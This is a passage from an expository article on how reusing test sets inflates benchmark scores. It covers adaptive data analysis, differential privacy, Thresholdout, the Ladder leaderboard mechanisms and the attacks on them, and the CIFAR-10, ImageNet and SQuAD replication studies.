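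*Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) also shows, with a proof obtained using ChatGPT, that an analyst with unlimited computing power can force any method that uses no randomness into an error of more than 10 points within order $n\log n$ questions. If the analyst has realistic computing power, a method without randomness can still answer about $n^2$ questions, under a standard cryptographic assumption. But the method has to be designed for this. Reporting exact or rounded scores is not enough, as the random-guess vote shows.

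The hardness results apply to methods that must answer every question accurately. A leaderboard can avoid them by giving less feedback, for instance by releasing a score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best.

### Worst cases and ordinary research

These results show how much some analyst could inflate the score on some dataset, but they do not predict how much a typical research team will. The competitor who submits random lists makes no attempt to solve the task, so all of the apparent progress is noise. A researcher usually has some reason to think a change will help on new data, so if the score rises, part of the increase may be real.

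The analyst in the hardness proofs is even less typical, because this analyst already knows the population and so would have no reason to ask about it. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) calls such an analyst too strong for most applications and studies a version in which the analyst and the method know equally little about the population. The limit of order $n^2$ still holds, but the proof needs a stronger cryptographic assumption.

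Analysts who respond to feedback without exploiting it fully may fall between $\log k$ and $k$. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) models an analyst's knowledge as a system that changes with each answer, and restricts how it can change. The resulting bounds range smoothly from the rate for fixed questions to the best known rate for adaptive ones. Some forms of gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, satisfy these restrictions. Feedback is also harder to exploit on tasks with many possible labels than on yes-or-no tasks.

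A well-meaning competitor could still come close to the vote by accident. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* notes that its attack resembles common methods for combining models, a standard way to improve predictions. Someone who submits many variants, keeps those with good public scores and combines them follows the same three steps. Unlike the attack's submissions, these variants contain real information and share many of their errors, so combining them may also improve predictions on new data. The public score alone cannot show how much of a gain is real improvement and how much comes from fitting the test labels.

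## Methods that let one test set be reused safely

The majority-vote attack works by combining 400 scores, each of which reveals a little about the hidden labels. An organiser who controls the test data can prevent this by releasing less information. The methods below withhold most scores, add random noise to the ones they release, or do both. Their guarantees hold no matter how a developer uses the feedback.

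### Counting what the feedback can reveal

The union-bound argument about the majority vote applies to any kind of feedback. If a developer learns only the answers to $b$ yes-or-no questions about the test set, the final model comes from a fixed list of at most $2^b$ models. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the error margin that holds for every model on the list is 2.3 points after 10 answers and 18.7 points after 1,000.

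The answers reveal much less if nearly all of them are the same. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* uses this fact in a method called *SparseValidate*. The developer asks whether a model fails some check on the holdout set, such as a minimum accuracy, and the method stops answering after a set number of failures. With 1,000 checks and at most five failures, there are about $8.3 \times 10^{12}$ possible series of answers, roughly as many as for 43 unrestricted yes-or-no answers. This reduces the margin from 18.7 points to 4.1.

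### Differential privacy

Counting works only if the number of possible answers is small. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three other computer scientists defined in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a database, limits what the answers reveal in another way. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example and any set $O$ of possible outputs,

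$$P(M(S) \in O) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(S') \in O) + \delta$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, replacing one example hardly changes the probability of any result.

A model that fits the test labels closely has to depend on individual test examples, so privacy limits overfitting. To see how much, let $M(S)$ be the model a developer ends up with after private feedback from test set $S$. Replace test example $x_i$ with a new example $x'$ from the same population, and call the result $S'$. Since $x_i$ and $x'$ are interchangeable,

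$$P(M(S)\text{ right on }x_i) = P(M(S')\text{ right on }x') \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(S)\text{ right on }x') + \delta$$

The left-hand side, averaged over all test examples, is the model's expected test score. The probability on the right is its expected population performance, because $x'$ was not used to choose $M(S)$. The expected optimism is therefore at most $e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + \delta$, or about one percentage point if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $\delta$ is negligible. Later theorems also bound the probability of a large error.

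Two further properties make the definition suitable for repeated feedback. Anything a developer computes from private answers, without other access to the data, is also private, including a new model based on those answers. A sequence of private steps remains private even when each step depends on earlier results, though the guarantee weakens with each step. Hardt says this second property distinguishes differential privacy from other notions of stability.

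The usual way to make a test score private is to add noise. Changing one of $n$ examples moves the score by at most $1/n$, so adding noise of scale $\sigma$ from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with exponential tails, gives $\varepsilon = 1/(\sigma n)$. Over $k$ answers, the total $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{k}/(\sigma n)$. More noise gives better protection but less accurate answers. At the best balance, the error from noise and the error from overfitting are both about $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$, which is why the number of safe questions grows as the square of the test set's size.

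*Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) compares adding noise to scores with reporting them exactly. With exact scores, the worst-case error grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ questions and $n$ test examples. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 multiplies that error by 10, but multiplies the error with noisy scores by only about 3.

### Thresholdout

Adding noise to every answer is wasteful when most answers would tell the developer nothing new. A developer already knows each model's training score, and often needs the holdout set only to check that this score is not misleading. Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout for this situation. The developer can use the training set freely but can reach the holdout set only through the following procedure:

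1. Choose a threshold $T$, a noise scale $\sigma$ and a budget $B$. Add Laplace noise of scale $2\sigma$ to $T$ to get a noisy threshold.
2. For each model the developer asks about, compute its average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. Add fresh noise of scale $4\sigma$ to the noisy threshold. If the two scores differ by no more than the result, return the training score.
4. Otherwise, return the holdout score plus noise of scale $\sigma$, reduce the budget by one, and draw new noise for the threshold.
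5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

Suppose the threshold is four points and a model scores 83% on the training set and 82% on the holdout set. Thresholdout will usually return 83%, so the developer learns only that the two scores are close. If the training score is 95% instead, Thresholdout will return a score near 82% and use up one unit of budget.

The total privacy loss is at most $2B/(\sigma n)$, however many questions the developer asks. It depends on the number of times the scores disagree, because answering the other questions through the noisy comparison adds almost no privacy loss. Computer scientists call this the sparse vector technique.

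Dwork and colleagues tested the method on a version of Freedman's paradox. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 attributes of random noise and a random yes-or-no label, and split the records equally into training and holdout sets. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, chose those with the strongest training correlations, and combined them into a classifier.

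No classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. With an ordinary holdout set, the classifier with 500 attributes scored above 63% on both the training and holdout sets. An analyst who saw the two scores agree would have thought the result was real. With Thresholdout, the classifier did not overfit the holdout set, and its reported accuracy was a valid estimate to within the threshold of four points.

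This worked because the threshold of 0.04 was well above the typical chance difference between the training and holdout correlations. A noise attribute's correlation with the label has a standard deviation of 0.01 on each set, so the difference between the two correlations has a standard deviation of about 0.014. Thresholdout therefore nearly always returned the training correlation, and the analyst learned almost nothing about chance patterns in the holdout set.

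In a second experiment, the researchers gave 20 of the attributes a weak but real connection to the label by shifting their averages by 0.06 in its direction. These attributes stand out from the noise by about six standard deviations. The analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout, without overfitting. The best possible classifier would be right about 61% of the time, which is lower than the false accuracy in the first experiment.

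### The guarantee and the data it requires

The theorem for Thresholdout concerns $m$ questions and a tolerance $\tau$. With probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer is within $\tau$ of the population value until the developer has asked about $B$ models whose training scores are wrong by more than $\tau/2$. The holdout set must have a size of order

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\,\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}\right)}\right\}$$

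The first factor is the holdout size needed if all $m$ questions were fixed in advance. The second accounts for adaptivity and depends mainly on the budget. The number of questions can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of misleading training scores grows more slowly than the square of that size. This is consistent with the hardness results of Steinke and Ullman, because their analyst would use up the budget.

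The constants hidden in this formula are very large. For 1,000 questions, a budget of 10, a tolerance of five points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 69 million holdout examples. Using a fresh test set for every question would take only about 2.1 million examples in total.

The counting argument behind SparseValidate needs fewer examples. If the procedure compares the two scores without noise and, when they disagree, releases the holdout score rounded to a multiple of 7.5 points, the same guarantee requires about 290,000 examples. The privacy bound can grow more slowly, with $\sqrt{B}$ instead of $B$, but with these constants that form is the smaller one only for budgets above about 30,000.

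Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use. In their experiments, they used less noise than the proof requires and drew it from a normal distribution instead of a Laplace distribution. The results show that the method can work with 10,000 holdout examples, but the theorem does not cover these experiments.

The best method also depends on the number of rounds of feedback. If an analysis has $r$ rounds and the analyst picks the questions within each round together, some methods have error of order $r\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. Liu and colleagues simulated an analyst who asked about 400 attributes at once and then asked one final question. Splitting the data into a separate part for each round gave the smallest error. When the analyst asked 400 questions one after another, adding normally distributed noise worked better. They also built a tool that uses an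 analysis's code to calculate an upper limit on its number of rounds.

### The Ladder

A leaderboard has a simpler task than Thresholdout. It does not have to give an accurate score for every submission, only for the best one so far. Blum and Hardt measure its accuracy by the leaderboard error,

$$\max_{t \le k}\ \left|\,\max_{i \le t} A(f_i) - R_t\,\right|$$

where $R_t$ is the score on display after submission $t$. The Ladder keeps this error small with one rule, which depends on a step size $\eta$:

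1. Score the new submission on the hidden test set.
2. If its score beats the score on display by more than $\eta$, round it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and display it.
3. Otherwise, leave the display unchanged.

If the step size is one point and the displayed score is 80%, a submission that scores 80.8% leaves the display unchanged, and one that scores 81.3% changes it to 81%.

The random-guess attack fails against this rule because the competitor can no longer tell which lists scored slightly above one half. If the competitor submitted 400 random lists in turn, an average of fewer than seven would set a new record, even if the rule required no minimum improvement, because each record makes the next one less likely. The competitor would therefore have only a handful of lists to combine.

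The proof covers every strategy. A score between 0 and 1 can rise by a full step of $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times. A list of the submissions that changed the displayed score, with each new value, describes everything a competitor has seen. Blum and Hardt show that this list takes at most $(1/\eta + 2)\log_2(4k/\eta)$ bits for $k$ submissions. The counting argument then applies, with an extra error of up to $\eta$ from the steps.

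A larger step reveals less but makes the display coarser. The best balance gives an error of order

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

The Ladder's error bound depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm. The hardness results for adaptive questions do not apply, because the Ladder does not give an accurate score for submissions that fail to beat the best score so far.

The Ladder's guarantee is still weak for a leaderboard of ordinary size. With 10,000 test examples, 1,000 submissions and 95% confidence, the best step size is about five points and the total margin is about 16 points. With the same test set and number of submissions, the majority vote would inflate the score by only about seven points on a leaderboard that reports exact scores. The Ladder's bound becomes more useful as submissions accumulate. Its margin would rise only to about 19 points after a million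 submissions, and well before that point, a competitor who saw exact scores could have worked out every label.

### The parameter-free version and the Kaggle test

Organisers would have trouble choosing a step size in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version without one. It compares each submission with the previous best on the same test examples, and displays the new score if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference. With 4,000 test examples, the new model must be about 0.2 points better if exactly one of the two models is right on 2% of the examples, and about 0.7 points better if that share is 20%.

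This resembles a significance test at roughly the 0.15 level. Blum and Hardt call its use mainly heuristic, because the submissions may depend on the test set and the rule makes many comparisons without correcting for them.

They attacked this version with random lists on 4,000 scored labels, changing the majority vote to combine only the lists that had improved the displayed score. The attack inflated the final score no more than picking the best of that many random lists would have.

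They then replayed 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest, which used 3,600 examples for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the private one. The Ladder's rankings were close to Kaggle's. On the private leaderboard, only the sixth and eighth entries in the top 10 swapped places. On the public one, the fifth entry fell to seventh and the next two each moved up one place.

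These changes were too small to detect reliably with the available data. Blum and Hardt used the private data to compare the top public submission with each of the next nine. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only the eighth and ninth differed significantly from it.

The replay shows that the Ladder would have done little harm to the rankings in this contest. The contest had little overfitting, so the replay is not evidence that the Ladder prevents it in practice. The teams had also prepared their submissions in response to Kaggle's exact scores, and might have worked differently with less feedback.

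### Ways around the Ladder

Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, shows that the parameter-free version is open to a simple attack. If a competitor changes one answer from wrong to right, the score rises by $1/n$, which equals the standard error of the difference, so the displayed score does not change. But if the competitor corrects two answers at once, the score rises by $2/n$, while the standard error is only about $1.4/n$. The displayed score then changes, and the competitor learns that both answers are right. Repeating this with other pairs keeps raising the score.

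A fixed step size prevents this, but competitors can still open several accounts. The Ladder keeps a separate record for each account, so a competitor with $M$ accounts receives up to $M$ times as many updates. Zheng's bound on the error then grows like $(M\log(k)/n)^{1/3}$. If the competitor uses a new account for every submission, the Ladder protects no better than an ordinary leaderboard with rounded scores. Blum and Hardt suggest keeping one record for each rank instead of each team, which does not depend on competitors having only one account.

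Hiding the scores and showing only exact ranks does not help. Zheng describes a competitor who alternates between two accounts, changing one answer each time. If the account with the latest change overtakes the other, the change was right. The competitor can correct every answer this way without seeing any scores.

Zheng also drops the original rule's requirement of a minimum improvement, since rounding to multiples of $\eta$ already has nearly the same effect. As a rough guide, Zheng says that a precision of 0.1 needs 1,000 examples and a precision of 0.01 needs a million. These estimates leave out constants and logarithms. With them included, Zheng's theorem requires about 22 million examples for a precision of 0.01 after 1,000 submissions from one account, with 95% confidence.

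### Adding noise to the Ladder

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) combines the Ladder with differential privacy. The Shaky Ladder adds Laplace noise both to the comparison with the previous best and to any score it releases. Its error is of order $n^{-2/5}$, ignoring logarithms, compared with $n^{-1/3}$ for the original Ladder.

The unusual exponent comes from balancing the noise, the step size and the total privacy loss. If each update has privacy level $\varepsilon$, the noise has scale about $1/(\varepsilon n)$, and the step $\lambda$ must be at least that large. There are at most about $4/\lambda$ updates, so the total privacy loss is of order $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\lambda}$. Setting this equal to $\lambda$ gives $\varepsilon \approx \lambda^{3/2}$, and substituting that into $\lambda \approx 1/(\varepsilon n)$ gives $\lambda^{5/2} \approx 1/n$.

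The noise is necessary for this improvement. Hardt proves that if a leaderboard's released scores stay very close to the exact test scores, its worst-case error cannot shrink faster than about $n^{-1/3}$. The proof leads to a practical attack on the original Ladder. A competitor who is sure of the answers to some easy examples first gets them wrong on purpose, then corrects a few in each submission while guessing randomly on the hard examples. Each submission then beats the previous best score by more than the step size, so the Ladder releases its score, which reveals how well the random guesses did.

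In Hardt's simulations, adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt{n}$ to each released score removed most of the benefit of a majority vote. This is less noise than the theorem requires, but its standard deviation is still three percentage points with 10,000 examples.

Nobody has found a leaderboard that achieves the best conceivable rate, $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, for every strategy. Hardt conjectures that an error of order $n^{-1/2}$ is possible, but shows that reaching it would also solve a long-standing problem about answering adaptive questions.

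The next table compares the worst-case guarantees. The last two columns show how each bound changes if constants stay the same. The second-to-last column assumes 10,000 test examples, and the last ignores logarithms of $n$.

| Feedback | Scores kept accurate | Order of the error | Effect of going from 1,000 to 1 million models | Effect of 100 times as many test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, models fixed in advance | All | $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ | 1.4 times larger | 10 times smaller |
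| Exact scores, adaptive | All | $\sqrt{k/n}$ | 32 times larger | 10 times smaller |
| Noisy scores, adaptive | All | $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$ | 5.6 times larger | 10 times smaller |
| Ladder | Best so far | $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ | 1.1 times larger | 4.6 times smaller |
| Shaky Ladder | Best so far | $\log(k)^{2/5}\log(kn)^{1/5}/n^{2/5}$ | 1.4 times larger | 6.3 times smaller |

### When there is more than one kind of best

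The Ladder relies on new records being rare, which is a reasonable assumption for a leaderboard with a single score. But many benchmarks now report several scores, such as mathematics, coding and translation for a language model, and different users care about different combinations. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that having several scores can remove most of the Ladder's advantage.

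In their setting, a benchmark measures $d$ criteria. Each time a developer submits a model, a user chooses how to weight the criteria, and the benchmark has to report the best weighted score among all models so far. Suppose the criteria are scores on two tasks, and three models submitted in turn score 90% and 10%, 60% and 60%, and 10% and 90%. The second model beats the first by 10 points if the tasks count equally. The third beats both by at least 30 points if only the second task counts. Each model is the best so far under some weighting, although none is better than the others on both tasks.

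Allouah and Duchi define the frontier capacity as the length of the longest sequence of score profiles in which each new profile beats every earlier one by a given margin under some allowed weighting. For a single criterion and a margin $\gamma$, this is about $1/\gamma$, as in the Ladder. If users can weight the criteria however they like, it can grow exponentially with $d$.

Their main theorem gives the test-set size needed for a fixed accuracy and confidence. The size grows like $\log k$ if the number of criteria is fixed, but like $\sqrt{k}$ if the number of criteria is at least a constant times $\log k$. The $\sqrt{k}$ rate is as bad as having to answer every adaptive question accurately. Increasing $k$ from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles $\log k$ but multiplies $\sqrt{k}$ by about 32.

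The proof uses a leaderboard to answer questions about the data. The analyst prepares a long sequence of profiles, each certain to be the best so far under its own weighting, and adds to each a small amount that depends on the answer to a question. Because the leaderboard must report the best score accurately, each reported score reveals the answer. This works even if the analyst fixes all the weightings in advance. It also works if the leaderboard identifies only an approximate winner, because the analyst can submit pairs of models and infer the answer from which one wins.

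Restricting the weightings helps considerably. If users can rank models on only one criterion at a time, the capacity grows in proportion to $d$, and the $\sqrt{k}$ rate applies only when there are about as many criteria as submissions.

### The Frontier Ladder

For benchmarks with few criteria, Allouah and Duchi extend the Shaky Ladder. Their Frontier Ladder keeps a set of released score profiles and handles each submission as follows:

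1. Compute the new model's score on every criterion.
2. Find the allowed weighting under which the model improves most on the best profile in the set.
3. Compare that improvement with a threshold, using noise to protect the comparison.
4. If the improvement is large enough, add noise to the profile and put it in the set.
5. Answer the user's request with the best score in the set under the requested weighting.

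The second step must cover every weighting, because a model that is no improvement for the current user may be the best for a later one. If users can choose any weighting, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the largest improvement efficiently.

The frontier capacity limits how many profiles the method can release, and the required test set grows roughly with the square root of that capacity. Organisers can also publish the whole set of noisy profiles with a guarantee of the same order. When the capacity is very large, adding noise directly to each reported best score works better than using the profiles, and gives the $\sqrt{k}$ rate.

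### Attacks on language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi used stored results from four language-model benchmarks to test how much harm the extra feedback can do. They adapted the majority-vote attack, using language models in place of random labels. They chose two models that tended to fail on different prompts and created thousands of random routers, each of which sent each prompt to one of the two models. For each prompt, a final router then followed the majority of the routers that had looked good.

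The researchers compared two forms of feedback. Scalar feedback released a router's average score only if it set a new record. Pareto feedback released a router's score on every criterion unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. They randomly split the prompts into a reused set, which supplied the feedback, and a held-out set. They repeated the attack 250 times.

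The score gap in the table is the largest difference during an attack between the published best score and the best score on the held-out set. The table gives the 90th percentile of this gap, so the gap was smaller in nine attacks out of ten. A false winner is a final router that ranked first on the reused set but not on the held-out set.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused examples | Submissions | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
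|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | | 8.4 points | 4.1 points | 95.2% | 48.5% |

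No final router ranked first on the held-out set in any trial. On HELM Capabilities, the final router's average rank under Pareto feedback was 1.3 on the reused set and 5.7 on the held-out set.

The number of routers that received feedback explains most of the difference. On HELM Capabilities, Pareto feedback released the profiles of about 1,018 random routers per attack, while scalar feedback released about two scores. On HELM Lite, which has the most criteria, Pareto feedback released the profiles of nearly 13,000 random routers, about 40% of the total.

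Part of the score gap comes from ordinary differences between the two sets of prompts, not from the attack. On HELM Lite, the gap with scalar feedback was 2.0 points even though that feedback released a random router's score in fewer than one attack in 100, so almost all of that gap must come from these differences. The same is probably true of much of the gap on LiveBench, which had only 204 reused examples. The difference between the two kinds of feedback, ranging from 2.5 to 8.5 points, is a better measure of what the richer feedback added.

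The attack also had favourable conditions. The researchers chose the two models for their complementary errors, and three of the four benchmarks allowed more than 32,000 submissions on fewer than 3,000 examples. A benchmark that limits submissions would be much harder to exploit this way.

Requiring a minimum improvement of half a point on HELM Capabilities reduced the share of false winners to 66.8% under Pareto feedback and 8.4% under scalar feedback. Larger minimums reduced the share further but also withheld real improvements, which eventually made the published scores less accurate.

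Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary model development runs into this problem. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons influenced later models and test whether the gains persist on new data. It is also unknown whether a method simpler than the Frontier Ladder could work with test sets of realistic size, and whether the guarantee could depend on the profiles that real models have rather than on the worst possible profiles.

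### Costs and practical use

All of these methods give developers less information. Thresholdout may return a training score that is wrong by about the threshold, and it stops returning scores when the budget runs out. The Ladder gives no new score for small improvements, even if they are real. Such improvements are common and can change the rankings, as on the drug-solubility leaderboard. The Ladder would show none of them at the five-point step that suits its guarantee for 10,000 examples.

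Organisers can choose smaller steps or less noise, as the experiments did, but they then lose the proven guarantee. They must also choose these settings before they know how many submissions will arrive or how much the models will differ. Zheng's attack defeats the version of the Ladder that avoids this choice.

The methods also require someone to control access to the test data. They cannot protect a benchmark with public labels, such as the Therapeutics Data Commons leaderboards, or a validation split that developers score on their own computers. The methods limit what developers learn about the test set, but many benchmarks publish scores for each task, which reveals more than a single average does.

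The tests published with these methods used artificial data, simulated attacks or stored results. Dwork and colleagues called for more empirical work on when and how to apply the theory. In 2015, Blum and Hardt named a trial in a real competition as a next step. At the time, Kaggle relied mainly on limiting how often teams could submit, and to some extent on rounding scores. A live trial could also show whether competitors would submit better models if only clear improvements counted, which replayed submissions cannot show.

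## What new test sets and Kaggle's hidden scores show

The attacks on leaderboards and language-model benchmarks were deliberate, whereas most researchers who reuse a test set are trying to build a better model. We therefore can't tell from the attacks how much ordinary research inflates scores. Researchers have measured that in two ways. Some have built a new test set for an old benchmark and scored published models on it. Others have used data from competitions whose organisers scored every submission on a second set of examples and hid those scores until the end.

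### Rebuilding the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets

By 2018, researchers had been comparing models on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for almost ten years, and many had tuned hyperparameters on them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked whether the published scores would be as high on new images in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). They had no second test set from the original source, so they built one by following the procedure of CIFAR-10's creators as closely as they could.

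The original images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures that its creators found by entering about 75,000 nouns into search engines. Paid students then picked out clear examples of ten classes, such as airplanes and cats. The replication had five steps:

1. Find the search keyword behind every CIFAR-10 image. The most common keyword for airplanes was "stealth bomber", so a new set of ordinary airliners would have been a different test.
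2. Have one researcher play the part of the students, following the original instructions to select about 9,000 unused images for the 250 most common keywords.
3. Have a second researcher remove unclear images.
4. Sample about 2,000 images in the same keyword proportions as CIFAR-10, leaving out near-duplicates of the original images.
5. Score 30 existing models, after finishing the selection of images without running any model on them.

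Most of the deep networks lost between 4 and 10 percentage points. Retuning their hyperparameters recovered only about 0.6 points.

A year later, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did the same for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* ImageNet's creators had collected images from sites such as Flickr and shown them in grids to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who marked the images that belonged to a given class. Recht and colleagues gathered Flickr images from a similar period, showed each one to at least ten workers, and chose 10,000, ten for each class. They modelled this set on ImageNet's validation split because most papers use that split as a test set.

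Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop equaled about five years of progress. The table shows six of the models, and the discussion of the slopes below explains its last column.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop | Original rank | New rank | Drop on normal scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
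| CIFAR-10: ResNet, 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 points | 23 | 24 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points | 31 | 31 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points | 1 | 3 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet: ResNet, 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points | 21 | 21 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points | 64 | 64 | 0.31 |

The rankings hardly changed, and a straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the old one:

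$$\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad \hat{A}_{\text{new}} \approx 1.69\,\hat{A}_{\text{old}} - 72.7\%$$

$$\text{ImageNet:}\quad \hat{A}_{\text{new}} \approx 1.11\,\hat{A}_{\text{old}} - 20.2\%$$

### Separating adaptation from a harder test

Recht and colleagues divide the drop into the three parts introduced earlier. In their terms, the adaptivity gap is the optimism of the old score, the distribution gap is the effect of distribution shift, and the generalisation gap is the sampling error of the new set.

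With 10,000 images, the generalisation gap is at most about one point at 95% confidence and two points at 99.99%, so it cannot explain a drop of 11 points. Choosing the best model from a fixed list cannot explain the ImageNet drop either, because the union bound for a million models gives a margin of only 1.3 points on a validation split of 50,000 images. The remaining explanations are adaptive reuse, which could in principle cause a larger drop, and a difference between the old and new images.

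For a single model, the two scores cannot separate these causes. Recht and colleagues therefore compared older models with newer ones. The developers of later models had more test results to learn from, so if adaptation inflates scores, later models should have more optimism. Suppose that a later model truly performs better than an earlier one by $\Delta A$, and that its optimism is larger by $\Delta o$. Its score on the old test set is then higher by $\Delta A + \Delta o$. If the new test set is about as hard as the old one, its score there is higher by only $\Delta A$, so a plot of new scores against old ones has slope

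$$\frac{\Delta A}{\Delta A + \Delta o}$$

The slope of new scores against old ones is below 1 whenever optimism grows as models improve. In the extreme case, developers would keep raising the old score while the new one levelled off.

The slopes were instead above 1 on both benchmarks. The best CIFAR-10 model beats the 110-layer ResNet by 4.9 points of accuracy on the old images and 10.3 on the new ones. PNASNet beats AlexNet by 26.4 points on the old ImageNet images and 28.2 on the new ones. Recht and colleagues conclude that accuracy drops mainly because the new images are slightly harder.

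However, part of the slope comes from measuring accuracy in percent. When a test gets harder, a model near 100% tends to lose fewer percentage points than one in the middle of the range. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line fits better if each accuracy $A$ is replaced by $\Phi^{-1}(A)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function used earlier. They also give a simple theoretical model that would produce such a line. If image difficulty is normally distributed and each model has a fixed skill level, making every image harder by the same amount lowers $\Phi^{-1}(A)$ equally for all models.

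The drop on this scale, shown in the last column of the table, is nearly constant for CIFAR-10. A new test that is harder by the same amount for every model could therefore explain almost all of the slope of 1.69, even if newer models generalize no better to new images.

The CIFAR-10 results are still strong evidence against growing optimism. If one point of the best model's 98.4% had come from adaptation to the test set that the older models lacked, this calculation would put its accuracy on the new test set at about 93%, well below the 95.5% it achieved. The ImageNet results are less informative, because one point of optimism in PNASNet would have increased its drop on the normal scale by only 0.04, no more than the differences between the models in the table.

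Recht and colleagues also point out that the slope would not change if every model's score were inflated by the same amount. To detect such inflation, researchers would need a second test set from exactly the same source as the first.

### How noisy votes made the new ImageNet images harder

The new images may have been harder even though the researchers had tried to match them to the originals by selection frequency, the share of workers who say that an image belongs to its class. Images with a high selection frequency tend to be easier for models too. For each class, the researchers estimated the distribution of selection frequencies among the original images, then sampled Flickr images to match it.

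Small changes to this step had a large effect on accuracy. When the researchers took only images that at least 70% of workers had selected, average accuracy was 3.2 points below the original instead of 11.8. When they took the images that workers selected most often, it was 2.1 points above the original.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found an error in the matching. A selection frequency based on about ten workers is noisy, and the noise affects the two groups of images differently because the Flickr pool contained many unclear images, whereas ImageNet's creators had already filtered theirs. A Flickr image that eight out of ten workers selected is therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same result to be a mediocre image that got lucky votes. The same effect inflates the best of many test scores.

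Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with a simple model, in which true selection frequencies follow a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for Flickr images, and $\alpha+1$ and $\beta$ for ImageNet images. If $n$ workers judge each image, the matched set is distributed like a mixture of the two, with a share $n/(n+\alpha+\beta)$ from ImageNet and the rest from Flickr. With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten workers, 29% of the matched set would resemble unfiltered Flickr images.

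The original votes could not reveal this problem, because the researchers had used them to choose the images. By those votes, the new set looked slightly clearer than the old, with an average selection frequency of 73% versus 71%. Engstrom and colleagues collected fresh votes from 40 workers per image, and the average was 80.7% for the new set and 85.2% for the old. Both figures rose, probably because Engstrom's team screened workers more strictly. When the team repeated the matching with only five of the original votes per image, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise was the cause.

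They then estimated how models would have scored on new images with the same true selection frequencies as the originals. Reweighting the images by the fresh votes reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes still give a noisy estimate of an image's selection frequency, which biases the result. A standard correction for this bias reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and an explicit statistical model of the noise put it at 3.6, plus or minus 1.5.

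Engstrom and colleagues could not tell how much of the remaining 3.6 points is due to adaptation. Some may come from other differences in how the images were selected. For example, two generations of workers approved the original images, possibly by different standards, but only the second generation approved the new ones.

The correction also weakens the argument from the slope. On ImageNet the slope falls from 1.13 in their data to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. Each point gained on the old images therefore brought about one point on the new ones, but no longer clearly more than one. If the slope were 0.92, the bottom of this range, about two of the 26 points gained between AlexNet and PNASNet would not have carried over.

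### A replication in question answering

Image classification might have been unusually resistant to overfitting, so Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise for SQuAD in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. In this benchmark, a model answers a question by marking words in a Wikipedia passage. The main score, F1, measures the overlap between the marked words and the reference answer. SQuAD's organisers keep the test answers secret and require developers to upload their models, so Miller and colleagues could run more than 100 of them as submitted.

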